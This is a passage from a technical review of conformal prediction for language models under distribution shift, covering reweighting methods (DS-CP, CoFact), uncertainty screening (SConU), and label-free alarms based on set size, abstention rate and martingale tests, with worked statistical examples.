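Suppose there are 100 calibration prompts and 100 deployment prompts. The classifier gives 80 calibration prompts a probability of one third, so their weight is 0.5, and the other 20 a probability of 0.75, so their weight is 3. Scores are at most 0.70 for 76 of the prompts with weight 0.5 and 15 of those with weight 3. The ordinary threshold for a 90% target is the 91st smallest score, which is 0.70.

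For DS-CP, the total weight is 40 + 60 + 3 = 103, and the threshold must cover 90% of that total, or 92.7. Scores up to the old threshold of 0.70 account for only 76 × 0.5 + 15 × 3 = 83, so the threshold has to rise and the answer sets can grow. The old threshold covered 91% of the calibration prompts but only 75% of those that resemble the deployment prompts.

Under the 2019 method, a very unusual prompt could receive a full set while the others received small ones. DS-CP applies one threshold to the whole batch of deployment prompts, which keeps the sets usable but removes full sets as a warning about unusual prompts.

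### The coverage bound and its assumption

Lin and colleagues prove that DS-CP's average coverage is at least 1−α minus a penalty. For each calibration prompt, they take the total variation distance between the joint distributions of all the scores before and after swapping that prompt's score with the new prompt's. The penalty is the average of these distances, weighted by the calibration weights. If the scores are exchangeable, the penalty is zero and the usual guarantee returns. The proof requires λ to be at least the largest calibration weight. If scores never tie, coverage is also less than the sum of 1−α, the penalty and the expected share of the weight at infinity.

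Like the earlier bound, the penalty can't be calculated without the correct answers to deployment prompts. Under further independence assumptions, it is at most twice the weighted average distance between the score distribution at each calibration prompt's embedding and the score distribution at the new prompt's embedding. DS-CP can therefore work whenever the heavily weighted calibration prompts have score distributions similar to the new prompt's.

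DS-CP helps only if the model is about as reliable on deployment prompts as on calibration prompts with similar embeddings. Suppose a government changes a tax rate after calibration and users keep asking the same questions about it. The classifier can't distinguish the new prompts from the old ones, so all the weights stay close to 1 and the threshold barely moves, although the model's confident answer is now wrong. The assumption can also fail when the facts haven't changed. Two algebra problems that differ only in their numbers may have nearly the same embedding, even if the model can solve only one of them.

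### Higher coverage and larger sets

Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on the same 272 pairs of MMLU subjects and 16 open models on which the uncorrected threshold often failed. Median coverage rose for every model, and far fewer pairs were well below the 90% target. The sets generally became larger, though Lin and colleagues call the increase modest. They plot both results but don't tabulate the gains. A cumulative score gave a similar pattern.

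The gains were largest for the pairs that had lost the most coverage, while pairs that already met the target changed little. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that DS-CP does more than enlarge every set. The pattern gives that claim some support, but a uniformly higher threshold would also produce some of it, because a pair with 70% coverage can gain up to 30 points and a pair with 98% at most 2. Their main comparison is with standard conformal prediction at the same 90% target. Comparing DS-CP with an uncorrected method set to a stricter target, such as 95%, would separate the two explanations.

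They also varied the regulariser from zero to five times its default. Below the default, coverage could fall short for pairs with a large shift, so the weights alone were not always enough. Above it, coverage improved little and the sets grew quickly. Changing the embedding model or the classifier made little difference.

The tests used multiple-choice questions and a full batch of unlabelled questions from the new subject. A developer who has only a handful of new prompts can't estimate the weights reliably.

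### When the threshold becomes infinite

If too much weight is at infinity, no finite score can reach the required share, and every option stays in every set. With α = 0.1, this happens when the infinite score holds more than 10% of the total:

λ / (sum of the calibration weights + λ) > 0.1.

With the default regulariser, this means the calibration weights add up to less than nine times the largest weight. When all weights are equal, the condition reduces to the earlier rule that a 90% target requires at least nine calibration prompts.

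The effective sample size summarises how evenly the weights are spread:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For n equal weights it is n, and for the 100 prompts in the worked example it is 100² / 200 = 50. Let R be the sum of the weights divided by the largest weight. No weight exceeds the largest, so the sum of squares is at most the largest weight times the sum, which makes n_eff at least R. The sum of squares is also at least the square of the largest weight, which makes n_eff at most R². Therefore

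√n_eff ≤ R ≤ n_eff.

If the effective sample size is below 9, R is also below 9 and the threshold is always infinite. If it is 81 or more, R is at least 9 and the threshold is always finite. Between these values, whether the threshold is finite depends on the largest weight. Ten equal weights have an effective sample size of 10 and R = 10, so the threshold is finite. One weight of 1 and 700 weights of 0.01 have an effective sample size of about 60, but R is only 8, so the threshold is infinite. A developer should therefore check R directly. For a 95% target, the two limits are 19 and 361.

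When an infinite threshold puts every option in the answer set, too little of the calibration data resembles the deployment prompts. The full set doesn't reflect the model's confidence, because a prompt gets every option even if the model gives one of them a probability of 0.99. When the model is uncertain but the threshold is finite, the sets are usually large on some prompts and small on others. More labelled prompts from the new domain would solve the shortage of calibration data without any change to the model. Lin and colleagues also warn against reading the larger sets as a sign that the model has become reliable.

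The effective sample size can stay high even when none of the calibration data is relevant. Suppose a classifier separates two subjects perfectly and gives every calibration prompt a weight of 0.001. The default regulariser is then also 0.001, so the common factor cancels and the threshold is the same as without correction. Lin and colleagues write that uniformly low weights make DS-CP more cautious, but this requires a regulariser that doesn't shrink with the weights. Under the default, the sets become full when the weights are very uneven, but a general lack of similar prompts can go unnoticed.

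### Updating the weights as prompts arrive

The mix of prompts may change again after a developer has collected a batch and set the threshold. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the weights for each new prompt and uses them to filter claims, without needing labels for the new responses.

CoFact estimates each density ratio from features of the prompt and the response. It runs several estimators at once, with one restarting after every prompt, another after every 2, another after every 4, and so on, because estimates from only the last few prompts would be noisy and estimates from the whole history would be slow to change. With each new prompt, every estimator adjusts its coefficients to distinguish calibration data from current data. CoFact averages the coefficients, giving more influence to estimators that have performed well, and calculates a weighted threshold for the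 claim scores.

CoFact assigns the new prompt's weight to the infinite score, as the 2019 method does. At a 90% target, a prompt whose weight exceeds one ninth of the total calibration weight gets an infinite threshold, so the filter deletes every claim. The resulting empty response counts as true and is the claim filter's counterpart to a full answer set.

The theoretical guarantee concerns the average error over many prompts. Let T be the number of prompts, n the number of calibration examples, and V the total change in the distribution of prompts and responses from step to step. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the gap between the average error rate and α is at most

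max{(V/T)^(2/3), T^(−1/2)} + n^(−1/2).

The gap shrinks to zero only if the average change per prompt, V/T, does too. If the distribution keeps changing by a fixed amount at each step, a longer run doesn't close the gap. Errors may also cluster in one period even when the overall average meets the target.

Hu and colleagues simulated four kinds of shift: a gradual transition, regular switching, a smooth wave and random switching. The shift favoured prompts with longer responses in the medical questions from MedLFQA, and people with less-viewed Wikipedia pages in the short biographies. Each run had 2,000 prompts and a 90% factuality target. The table shows averages over five runs with the gradual shift; the other three shifts gave similar results. The fixed threshold comes from Mohri and Hashimoto, and the prompt-dependent one from Cherian and colleagues.

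| Data | Method | Empirical factuality | Share of claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Fixed threshold | 81.1% | 91.2% |
| Medical answers | Prompt-dependent threshold | 94.0% | 38.9% |
| Medical answers | CoFact | 89.5% | 71.5% |
| Biographies | Fixed threshold | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Biographies | Prompt-dependent threshold | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| Biographies | CoFact | 89.6% | 74.8% |

On the medical answers, CoFact recovered about 8 points of factuality, but the share of claims it kept fell by about 20 points. The biographies had lost little factuality, so the correction there was small. These averages don't show how many responses lost every claim, so factuality could be lower among the responses that still contain claims. The share of claims kept is also harder to interpret, because it now depends on a threshold that changes as well as on the claims.

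Hu and colleagues also compared CoFact with a single set of weights fitted in advance to all the test prompts. Even when the shift stayed constant, factuality on the medical answers was 90.4% with CoFact and 85.9% with the fitted weights, though CoFact kept fewer of the claims (71.3% against 86.2%). A constant shift leaves no changes to track, so CoFact's higher factuality must come from how it estimates the weights.

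Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold after each labelled response. With its smallest step size, it did about as well on the medical answers as CoFact, which needed no labels from deployment. With a step size ten times as large, factuality rose above 97%, but the filter kept only about a fifth to a quarter of the claims.

Hu and colleagues evaluated CoFact on 1,450 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT, restricted to questions that Wikipedia could answer. They calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half. CoFact fell short of the target during the first 50 steps and came close to it after about 150, while the fixed threshold stayed below it. CoFact would therefore not give developers protection immediately after a sudden shift.

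CoFact assumes that the distribution of truth labels for a given prompt and response doesn't change. The simulated shifts satisfy this assumption because they resample prompts from one dataset with fixed labels. In deployment, a biography that names a company's chief executive becomes false when the company appoints someone else. The prompt, the response and the claim's score can all stay the same, so the weights don't correct for the change.

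A new model may also give different answers to the same prompts. When Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on another model's claims, the questions came from the same benchmarks, so weights based only on the prompts would have made little difference. CoFact's weights also depend on the response, so they could adjust for a change of model, but only if CoFact's features distinguish the two models' responses in a way that corresponds to differences in their errors.

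### Refusing uncertain prompts

Wang and colleagues leave the threshold unchanged and screen the deployment prompts. Their method, SConU, measures the model's uncertainty about each question by its predictive entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is an option's probability or sample frequency and the sum is over all options. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely.

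SConU then calculates

p-value = (1 + number of calibration prompts with at least the new prompt's entropy) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of calibration prompts. A small p-value means that few calibration prompts were as uncertain as the new one. Wang and colleagues refuse the prompt if the p-value is below a limit, which they set equal to α. With 499 calibration prompts and α = 0.28, the system refuses a prompt when fewer than 139 calibration prompts have at least its entropy. Without any shift, this is up to about 28% of prompts.

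The largest loss of coverage in the tests occurred when the Llama model answered mathematics questions using a threshold set on psychology questions, which gave 83% miscoverage. Screening reduced miscoverage to 15% among the questions that passed, well within the 28% target.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many questions the system refused, but the two percentages imply a minimum. Before screening, about 85 of the 500 mathematics questions had answer sets that contained the correct answer. Screening doesn't change the answer sets of the questions that pass, so at most about 85 such questions could pass. They made up 85% of the questions that passed, so at most about 100 passed and the system refused at least about 400, or 80%.

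The same calculation applies to the larger Qwen2.5-32B model with a threshold from biology. Its miscoverage in chemistry was 56% before screening and, according to Wang and colleagues, within the 20% target afterwards. At most 44% of the questions had a set with the correct answer, so to meet that target at most 55% could have passed, and the system must have refused at least 45%. In both cases, the screen met the target by answering far fewer questions and did not correct any answer sets.

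A variant called SConU-Pro counts a calibration prompt only if it is at least as uncertain as the new prompt and its own answer set, built with a threshold from the other calibration prompts, would contain the correct answer. The variant met the targets more consistently. With psychology or biology as calibration data, the sets that passed screening contained one answer on average, whereas before screening the average was below one in several disciplines. A developer who looked only at set size would think the system had improved and miss that it refused many of the questions.

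SConU-Pro is more consistent, but it refuses every prompt that the original test refuses, and possibly more, because the new count can never exceed the old one. It can also refuse more prompts than the chosen level allows even when new prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts. Wang and colleagues present its result as a valid p-value, which would rule this out. For example, if the sets miss the correct answer on exactly the most uncertain 28% of calibration prompts, none of those prompts counts. At a level of 0.28, the test then refuses any new prompt that is among the most uncertain 56%, which is twice the share that the level allows.

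### Screening one side breaks exchangeability

Even without a shift, the usual guarantee doesn't apply to the prompts that pass, because the threshold is set using all the calibration prompts, including the uncertain ones, while the test prompts that pass are a selected group. Their coverage can be higher or lower, depending on how often the model is right when it is confident.

In an invented example, calibration and deployment have the same mix of prompts. On 270 of 1,000 prompts, the model gives the four options nearly equal probabilities of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. On the other 730, it gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03, and its top option is correct on 460. If the 0.22 option is correct on at least ten of the 270 prompts, calibration for a 72% target gives a threshold of 0.78, which keeps options with a probability of at least 0.22.

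The flat prompts get all four options, so they are always covered, while the confident ones get a single answer. Overall coverage is (270 + 460) / 1,000, or 73%. The screen accepts all the confident prompts and refuses all the flat ones, because only 270 of the 1,000 calibration prompts are as uncertain. Coverage among the accepted prompts is lower, at 460/730, or 63%, because the screen has removed the prompts that the sets covered best.

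The developer could avoid this by choosing the entropy limit on separate data, applying it to both calibration and deployment prompts, and calculating the threshold only from calibration prompts that pass. If the original prompts were exchangeable, the selected ones would be too. This procedure still wouldn't protect against a shift among confident prompts. In Wang and colleagues' tests on health and economics questions, with matched calibration data, screening changed average miscoverage by less than 1.5 percentage points, so the loss in the invented example is possible but not typical.

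Confident errors pass the screen because entropy depends on how the probability is spread, not on which option is correct. If all 50 samples name the same wrong option, the entropy is zero. Every calibration prompt has at least that entropy, so the p-value is 1, the highest possible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two questions can have the same uncertainty score even though most samples are correct on one and nearly all are wrong on the other.

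SConU assumes that, among prompts with similar entropy, the answer sets contain the correct answer about as often in deployment as in calibration. This assumption fails for a subject in which the model has learned a common misconception. SConU suggests testing several measures of uncertainty and refusing a prompt if any of them looks unusual, but this would help only if at least one measure looks unusual on prompts affected by the misconception.

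### Using the model's internal states

An earlier form of reweighting works one token at a time. In *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024) store the model's internal state and the correct token's score at each position in the calibration texts. To choose a new token, the system finds the 100 stored states closest to the current one, gives closer states more weight, and calculates a threshold from their scores. The threshold determines a set of possible next tokens, so the guarantee is much narrower than one about a whole answer.

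In one experiment, the calibration sentences came from Wikipedia and the test sentences from a collection of web pages. Coverage was between 93.5% and 96.9%, above the 90% target. On translation from German and Japanese, coverage usually fell below the target, by up to about 8 points. Ulmer and colleagues also simulated a shift by adding noise to the model's internal representations. In open text generation, the token sets grew and coverage stayed close to the target. Ordinary nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a fixed total probability, lost coverage and its sets did not grow.

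With nearest neighbours, the size of a set no longer grows with the model's visible uncertainty. For translation from German, sets tended to be smaller when the entropy of the next token was higher, with a rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) of −0.14 without noise and −0.45 with the most noise. A large set indicates that the correct tokens had high scores in similar calibration contexts, even if the model is confident about the current token.

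This correction assumes that similar internal states have similar scores. It fails if a false belief produces a state close to states in which the model was previously right. Ulmer and colleagues point out that the coverage penalty is infeasible to estimate, and that choosing the weights from the data, as they do, departs from the assumptions of the original proof.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) also uses internal representations for robust conformal prediction with language models. A score based on these representations could help with confident errors if the model's internal state differs when its answer is wrong, even though the output probabilities don't. But the threshold still comes from calibration data, so the link between internal states and correctness also has to hold in the new domain. This needs testing, because Wagner's internal-state classifiers for unanswerable questions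 did much worse on a second benchmark.

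## Using set size and abstention rate as an alarm

None of the corrections that rely on unlabelled prompts protects against a model that has become less reliable on familiar-looking prompts. A developer can still watch the system's outputs and treat an unusual change as an alarm, but nearly always needs to know the correct answers to find out whether coverage has fallen.

### What to record

A developer can calculate several quantities from the system's logs without any correct answers:

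- for answer sets, the mean set size and the shares of prompts with empty, single-answer and full sets
- for abstention, the abstention rate
- for claim filters, the average share of claims deleted from a response and the share of empty responses
- for sampled answers, the share of prompts that exhaust the sampling budget

Set size and abstention rate each need a baseline, measured with the same threshold on held-out prompts from the calibration source. The alarm should detect decreases as well as increases, because coverage can also be lost when sets are very small, as in the tests that applied a threshold calibrated on psychology questions to other disciplines. The developer should also log the model version, sampling settings and threshold. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of a weighted threshold that has become infinite for high model uncertainty.

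Mean set size can hide large changes. In this invented example, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30.

| | Empty | One answer | Two answers | Three answers | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2% | 60% | 30% | 8% | 1.44 |
| Later window | 17% | 38% | 29% | 16% | 1.44 |

An alarm on the mean would not go off. A chi-squared test, which compares the count in each category with the expected count, would easily detect the change, because a window of 400 prompts would have 68 empty sets instead of 8. The empty sets alone limit coverage in the later window to 83%, so the developer knows without any labels that the system has missed a 90% target.

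Most sets can contain a single answer even when coverage is far below its target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease, none of them language models, on hospital records from a new population. For two of the models, 99% and 100% of the sets contained a single answer, but coverage was about 24%, against a target of 90%.

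Mean set size, like marginal coverage, can hide a problem in a small group. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) used synthetic data in which a tenth of the samples had become harder to classify. Standard conformal prediction produced some of the smallest sets on average, but its coverage of the hard samples was well below the target. A developer should therefore track the sets separately for each language, subject or customer where there are enough prompts.

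### A worked alarm for the abstention rate

Suppose a system normally abstains from 20% of prompts, and the developer checks the rate in windows of 400. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

An alarm set three standard errors above the baseline goes off when a window reaches 104 abstentions, or 26%. About 0.2% of windows reach this level by chance if nothing has changed, compared with about 96% if the true abstention rate has risen to 30%.

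The table shows how the window size changes the result, with the alarm always three standard errors above 20%.

| Prompts per window | Alarm level | Windows that trigger it at a true rate of 25% | At a true rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 7% | 37% |
| 400 | 26% | 34% | 96% |
| 1,600 | 23% | 97% | over 99% |

Larger windows detect smaller changes but take longer to fill. They also often miss a problem confined to a few prompts. If a new subject makes up a tenth of the prompts and the system abstains from 60% of those, the overall rate rises only to 24%. A window of 400 would then trigger the alarm about one time in five.

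These figures assume that the developer knows the baseline exactly. If the 20% is an estimate from 400 prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is 2.8 points. An alarm set at three standard errors then requires an observed rise of 8.5 points, and it detects a true rise from 20% to 30% only about 69% of the time. With 4,000 baseline prompts, the required rise is 6.3 points, close to the original 6. If the baseline estimate happens to be low, a developer who ignores its error will get repeated false alarms, because the alarm compares every later window with that same low estimate.

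Correlated prompts have a similar effect. Suppose users send ten prompts per conversation and the correlation between abstentions within a conversation is 0.2. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the standard error is 3.3 points instead of 2. An alarm at 26% then goes off in about 4% of unchanged windows. Claims from the same response are also correlated, so a developer should calculate the share of deleted claims in each response and average those shares, instead of pooling all the claims.

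Repeated checks create false alarms even when each check is sound. If a developer checks one window a day, and each check has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 55%. Tracking five signals in ten languages at the same rate would produce about 40 false alarms a year. For a single signal, raising the alarm threshold from 26% to 28% lowers the yearly chance to about 3%, but the alarm then detects a true rate of 30% in only 82% of windows instead of 96%.

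A monitor can raise frequent false alarms. In *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies language-model products that other language models grade, one comparison procedure raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing ever changed.

### Three conclusions that need different evidence

After an alarm, a developer may conclude that the outputs changed, that the prompts changed, or that coverage fell, but each of these conclusions requires its own evidence.

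| Conclusion | Evidence needed | A rival cause |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs changed | A difference from the baseline larger than sampling error, allowing for correlation and repeated checks | Chance |
| The prompts changed | A comparison of the old and new prompts, and unchanged results when the system reruns old prompts | A model update or a new sampling temperature |
| Coverage fell | Correct answers for a random sample of new prompts | More hard prompts of a familiar kind, whose larger sets still contain the correct answer |

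Sampling settings alone can have a large effect. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o as an email classifier on the same emails twice, first with deterministic outputs and then with random sampling, and calibrated each version to a limit of 1% false alarms. The system flagged 56% of the phishing and spam emails with deterministic outputs, but only 29% with one random sample per email.

A developer can distinguish a model update from a change in the prompts by regularly rerunning a fixed set of old prompts. If the abstention rate rises on new prompts but not on the old ones, an update is an unlikely explanation. *Who Drifted* applies the same idea to graders. It has the current grading model repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labelled items, so a growing gap between the grades and the human labels must come from the grader.

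A proven change in the prompts doesn't establish a loss of coverage. For example, a system abstained more often on voice-assistant requests in languages other than English, but the answers it still gave were mostly correct. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, notes that changed inputs need not reduce performance and that stable inputs do not guarantee correctness. The review found only two sources that monitor concept drift, another name for concept shift.

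Correia and Louizos describe two assumptions that could give a rough range for the missing scores. The optimistic one is that each option is correct as often as the model's probability implies, and the pessimistic one is that all options are equally likely to be correct. They find that the true scores usually lie between these extremes, but they cannot guarantee it. The model in the earlier example always gives four options probabilities of 0.85, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03 and returns only the top one, so the optimistic assumption implies coverage of 85% and the pessimistic one implies 25%. This range is the same for both of the earlier deployments, but the true coverage was 90% in one, which is outside the range, and 50% in the other.

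Some guarantees that need no labels are not about correctness. The basic guarantee in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is that a new response will probably be typical of the model's other responses, so a model that repeats a mistake can still meet it.

### Sequential tests of exchangeability

With fixed windows, the developer must choose a sample size in advance and correct for every additional check. A *conformal test martingale* avoids both problems by updating one running total after each new example. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) distinguishes martingales, which test whether the stream as a whole still behaves as before, from ordinary screening, which looks for individual unusual items.

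WATCH, a monitoring system by Prinster and colleagues, starts by giving each new example a p-value. This is roughly the share of nonconformity scores, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score, with ties broken at random. A badly fitting example gets a small p-value. If the examples are exchangeable, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

The martingale is the running wealth from a series of fair bets on the p-values, starting at 1. A bet on small p-values multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. Under exchangeability, the average factor is 1, so the wealth has no tendency to grow. If the scores rise after a shift, small p-values become common and the wealth grows. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would turn 1 into 111. WATCH divides the wealth among bets on small p-values, bets on large ones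 and no bet, and changes the mix as evidence arrives.

The alarm goes off when wealth reaches a chosen level c. Under exchangeability, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/c, by Ville's inequality (1939). With c = 100, the developer can check after every example, indefinitely, with at most a 1% chance of ever getting a false alarm.

WATCH runs two martingales. The main one uses the score of the true outcome, so it needs a label for every example. The other measures how far each new input lies from earlier ones and needs no labels. When the second martingale detects a shift in the inputs, WATCH starts reweighting the calibration data in the main one. If the main martingale then stays low, reweighting has corrected for the shift. If both martingales raise alarms, the inputs have changed too much for reweighting. If only the main one raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and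 outcomes has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tabular and image data, but not on language models. For harmful concept shifts in three tabular datasets, the main martingale raised an alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 labelled examples. A sequential test that tracked miscoverage directly needed 537, 603 and 803, with the same 1% limit on false alarms. But an ordinary, unweighted martingale also reacts to harmless shifts, because it responds to any departure from exchangeability. In a test on medical spending data, a mild shift in the inputs raised coverage above its target, and the unweighted martingale still raised an alarm, while the weighted version adapted to the shift and raised none.

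A developer could also apply a martingale to set sizes or abstentions, which can be measured without labels. For the system with a known abstention rate of 20%, a bet on a rise to 30% multiplies wealth by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 at each abstention and by 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 at each answer. At the old rate, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. If the rate is 30% from the start, wealth reaches 100 after about 170 prompts on average, which is less than half of a 400-prompt window.

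This bet is slower to detect a change after a long quiet period. After 1,000 normal prompts, its wealth has typically shrunk by a factor of more than 100 billion, and after a rise to 30% the wealth would take about 900 extra prompts to recover. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which WATCH also offers, solves this by adding up the wealth of bets started at every past moment. Its guarantee is weaker, since it ensures only that the average time to a false alarm is at least c examples.

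A martingale on set sizes handles repeated checks better than fixed windows, but it can show only that the outputs changed. Only the labelled martingale can detect confident errors that leave set sizes unchanged, because it tracks the scores of the correct answers, which rise when these errors occur.

Exchangeability can also fail without any harmful change. In a conversation, each prompt depends on the previous ones, so their order matters. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions the exchangeability assumption for models that keep adapting during deployment, because the model being monitored also produces the scores.

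### How well other label-free signals have worked

A limited search found no study that measured detection and false-alarm rates for set size or abstention rate as a signal of coverage loss in language models. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested other label-free signals on two small open models, Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, which chose one option from a list.

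Each test stream had 200 familiar prompts followed by 200 drawn partly or entirely from a shifted source. Saeed and colleagues set every alarm to go off on at most 5% of simulated unchanged streams. The table shows the share of streams detected when all of the last 200 prompts came from the shifted source. The first figure in each pair is for the smaller model.

| Signal | New domain | New mix of correct answers | Altered option lists | False alarms on fresh streams |
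|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top option's probability | 98%, 97% | 0%, 0% | 34%, 8% | 2%, 5% |
| Entropy | 33%, 6% | 0%, 0% | 9%, 5% | 4%, 4% |
| Distance from familiar prompts | 97%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% | 6%, 5% |
| Counts of predicted answers | 97%, 94% | 95%, 99% | 70%, 64% | 6%, 10% |

Probability and entropy both measure the model's uncertainty, but their detection rates for a new domain differed by 65 and 91 points. We therefore can't use these results to predict how well set size or abstention rate would detect one. The results do suggest that a developer should track which answers the system gives as well as how many.

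The table measures detection of shifts, whether or not they make the model less accurate. When the mix of correct answers changed, the fine-tuned smaller model was right on about 90% of the prompts, compared with 78.5% on the familiar tasks. An alarm would have correctly signaled a shift but wrongly suggested that the model was doing worse.

In a more direct test of abstention, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so that every possible answer was wrong. A conformal system that answers only when its set contains one option abstained on 36% of these prompts with the smaller model and 27% with the larger one. Its average abstention rates across nine other shifts, where most of its answers were right, were 46% and 26%. A developer could not have detected from a rise in abstention that every answer was wrong.

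*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) compared warning signals with measured coverage losses, though in decision-tree models rather than language models. It used eight supply-chain tasks, all of which faced the same shift at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points, yet three standard shift detectors raised an alarm on every task. The strength of their signals had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. The answer sets became smaller in the tasks with the worst losses.

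Lee's test sets contained roughly 89,000 or 403,000 records, enough to make harmless differences detectable, and one detector's alarm threshold was far below the conventional one. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer alarms, but the weak correlation suggests that it would not have distinguished the harmful shifts from the harmless ones.

### An experiment to test the alarm

Testing whether set size and abstention predict coverage loss would require many pairs of calibration and deployment sources, with correct answers for both. Researchers could start with the 272 pairs of MMLU subjects on which Lin and colleagues have already measured coverage and set size. A full test would add changes in language, difficulty and form, as well as free-form answers, claim filters and current commercial models.

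The pairs should include three kinds of case that could mislead an alarm:

- unchanged sources, split at random, to measure false alarms due to chance
- harmless changes, such as easier prompts or a new sampling temperature that leaves coverage intact
- harmful changes in which the model stays confident, such as outdated facts or a missing correct option

For each pair, the researchers would calibrate a threshold, record the signals in a baseline window and a deployment window, and measure coverage in both sources on at least 1,000 labelled prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1 percentage point when coverage is near 90%. They could define a harmful change as a drop in coverage of at least 5 points from the baseline source, and set each alarm so that 5% of the unchanged windows trigger it.

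Researchers should then report how often each signal detects harmful changes, how often it goes off for harmless ones, how long detection takes, and how closely the size of the signal follows the size of the loss. They should report results separately for plain and cumulative scores and for different thresholds, because the score and threshold determine whether uncertainty makes sets larger or smaller. Pairs that share a subject are not independent, so researchers should choose the alarm levels on some subjects and test them on others.

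The harmless changes matter because they may be common. Suppose 10% of windows have a real loss of coverage, 30% have a harmless change and 60% have no change. If the alarm detects 80% of the losses but also goes off for half of the harmless changes and 5% of the unchanged windows, 31% of alarms indicate a real loss. In a study that left out the harmless changes, this figure would be 73%.

### Labelling after an alarm, and without one

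Until such an experiment exists, an alarm is best used as a reason to start labelling. The developer draws a random sample of recent prompts, finds the correct answers and counts how many answer sets contain one. The sample needs to include prompts whose sets look normal, because confident errors produce normal-looking sets.

A sample of 100 prompts should have about 10 misses if coverage is 90% and about 20 if it is 80%. If the developer concludes that coverage has fallen whenever there are at least 16 misses, they will be wrong about 4% of the time when coverage is still 90%, and will detect a fall to 80% about 87% of the time. With 150 labeled prompts and a threshold of 22 misses, the detection rate rises to about 96% with a similar false-alarm rate.

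In general, to tell a coverage of p₀ from a lower one of p₁, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection, the developer needs about

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1−p₀)) + 1.28 √(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

labels. For 90% against 80%, this is about 100. For 90% against 85%, it is about 360, and for 90% against 87%, about 950. The comparison should use the coverage measured before deployment, not the nominal target, because one calibrated threshold can miss its target by a few points without any shift.

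A developer can estimate the joint error rate of a system that abstains from a random sample of all prompts. To estimate the error rate among answered prompts, the developer can sample directly from those prompts. Otherwise, if the system abstains on 60% of prompts, the developer needs a sample of 250 to get 100 answers.

The betting approach also works for labels. Once an alarm has started an audit, the developer can begin with a wealth of 1, double it at each miss and multiply it by 8/9 at each hit. If coverage is at least 90% and the prompts are independent, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If coverage is 80%, wealth reaches 20 after about 75 labels on average, so the developer can often stop labeling early.

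Developers need to keep labelling some data even when no alarm goes off. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the monitors that worked without labels gave a reliable signal. With ten random labels a day, a language-model developer could detect most falls in coverage from 90% to 80% within a few weeks.

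The labels also have to arrive in time. In the same simulation, a detector that received labels without delay raised an alarm soon after the classifier got worse. When the labels were a week late, the alarm came several steps later, with each step lasting about 1.7 days. When they were late by months or years, which is realistic for mental-health outcomes, the detector raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

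A language model can supply some of the labels if people check part of its work. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a model and corrects for the model's errors. In a question-answering test, the true error rate crossed its limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, while the monitor it was meant to improve on did so at step 530. The false alarm rate stayed below its 15% limit. The gain was small, but alarms came earlier when the labelling model was more accurate.

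Raising the threshold after an alarm does not replace labelling. Saeed and colleagues tested a system that switched to a stricter threshold when it detected a shift, with a 10% limit on the error rate among answered prompts. On MMLU questions, switching thresholds reduced the share of streams that exceeded the limit from 98% to 44% with the smaller model and from 100% to 84% with the larger one. On a set of customer requests, half of them outside the listed options, this share rose from 20% to 38% with the smaller model. The system abstained more often on these requests, but the answers it still gave were no less likely to be wrong.
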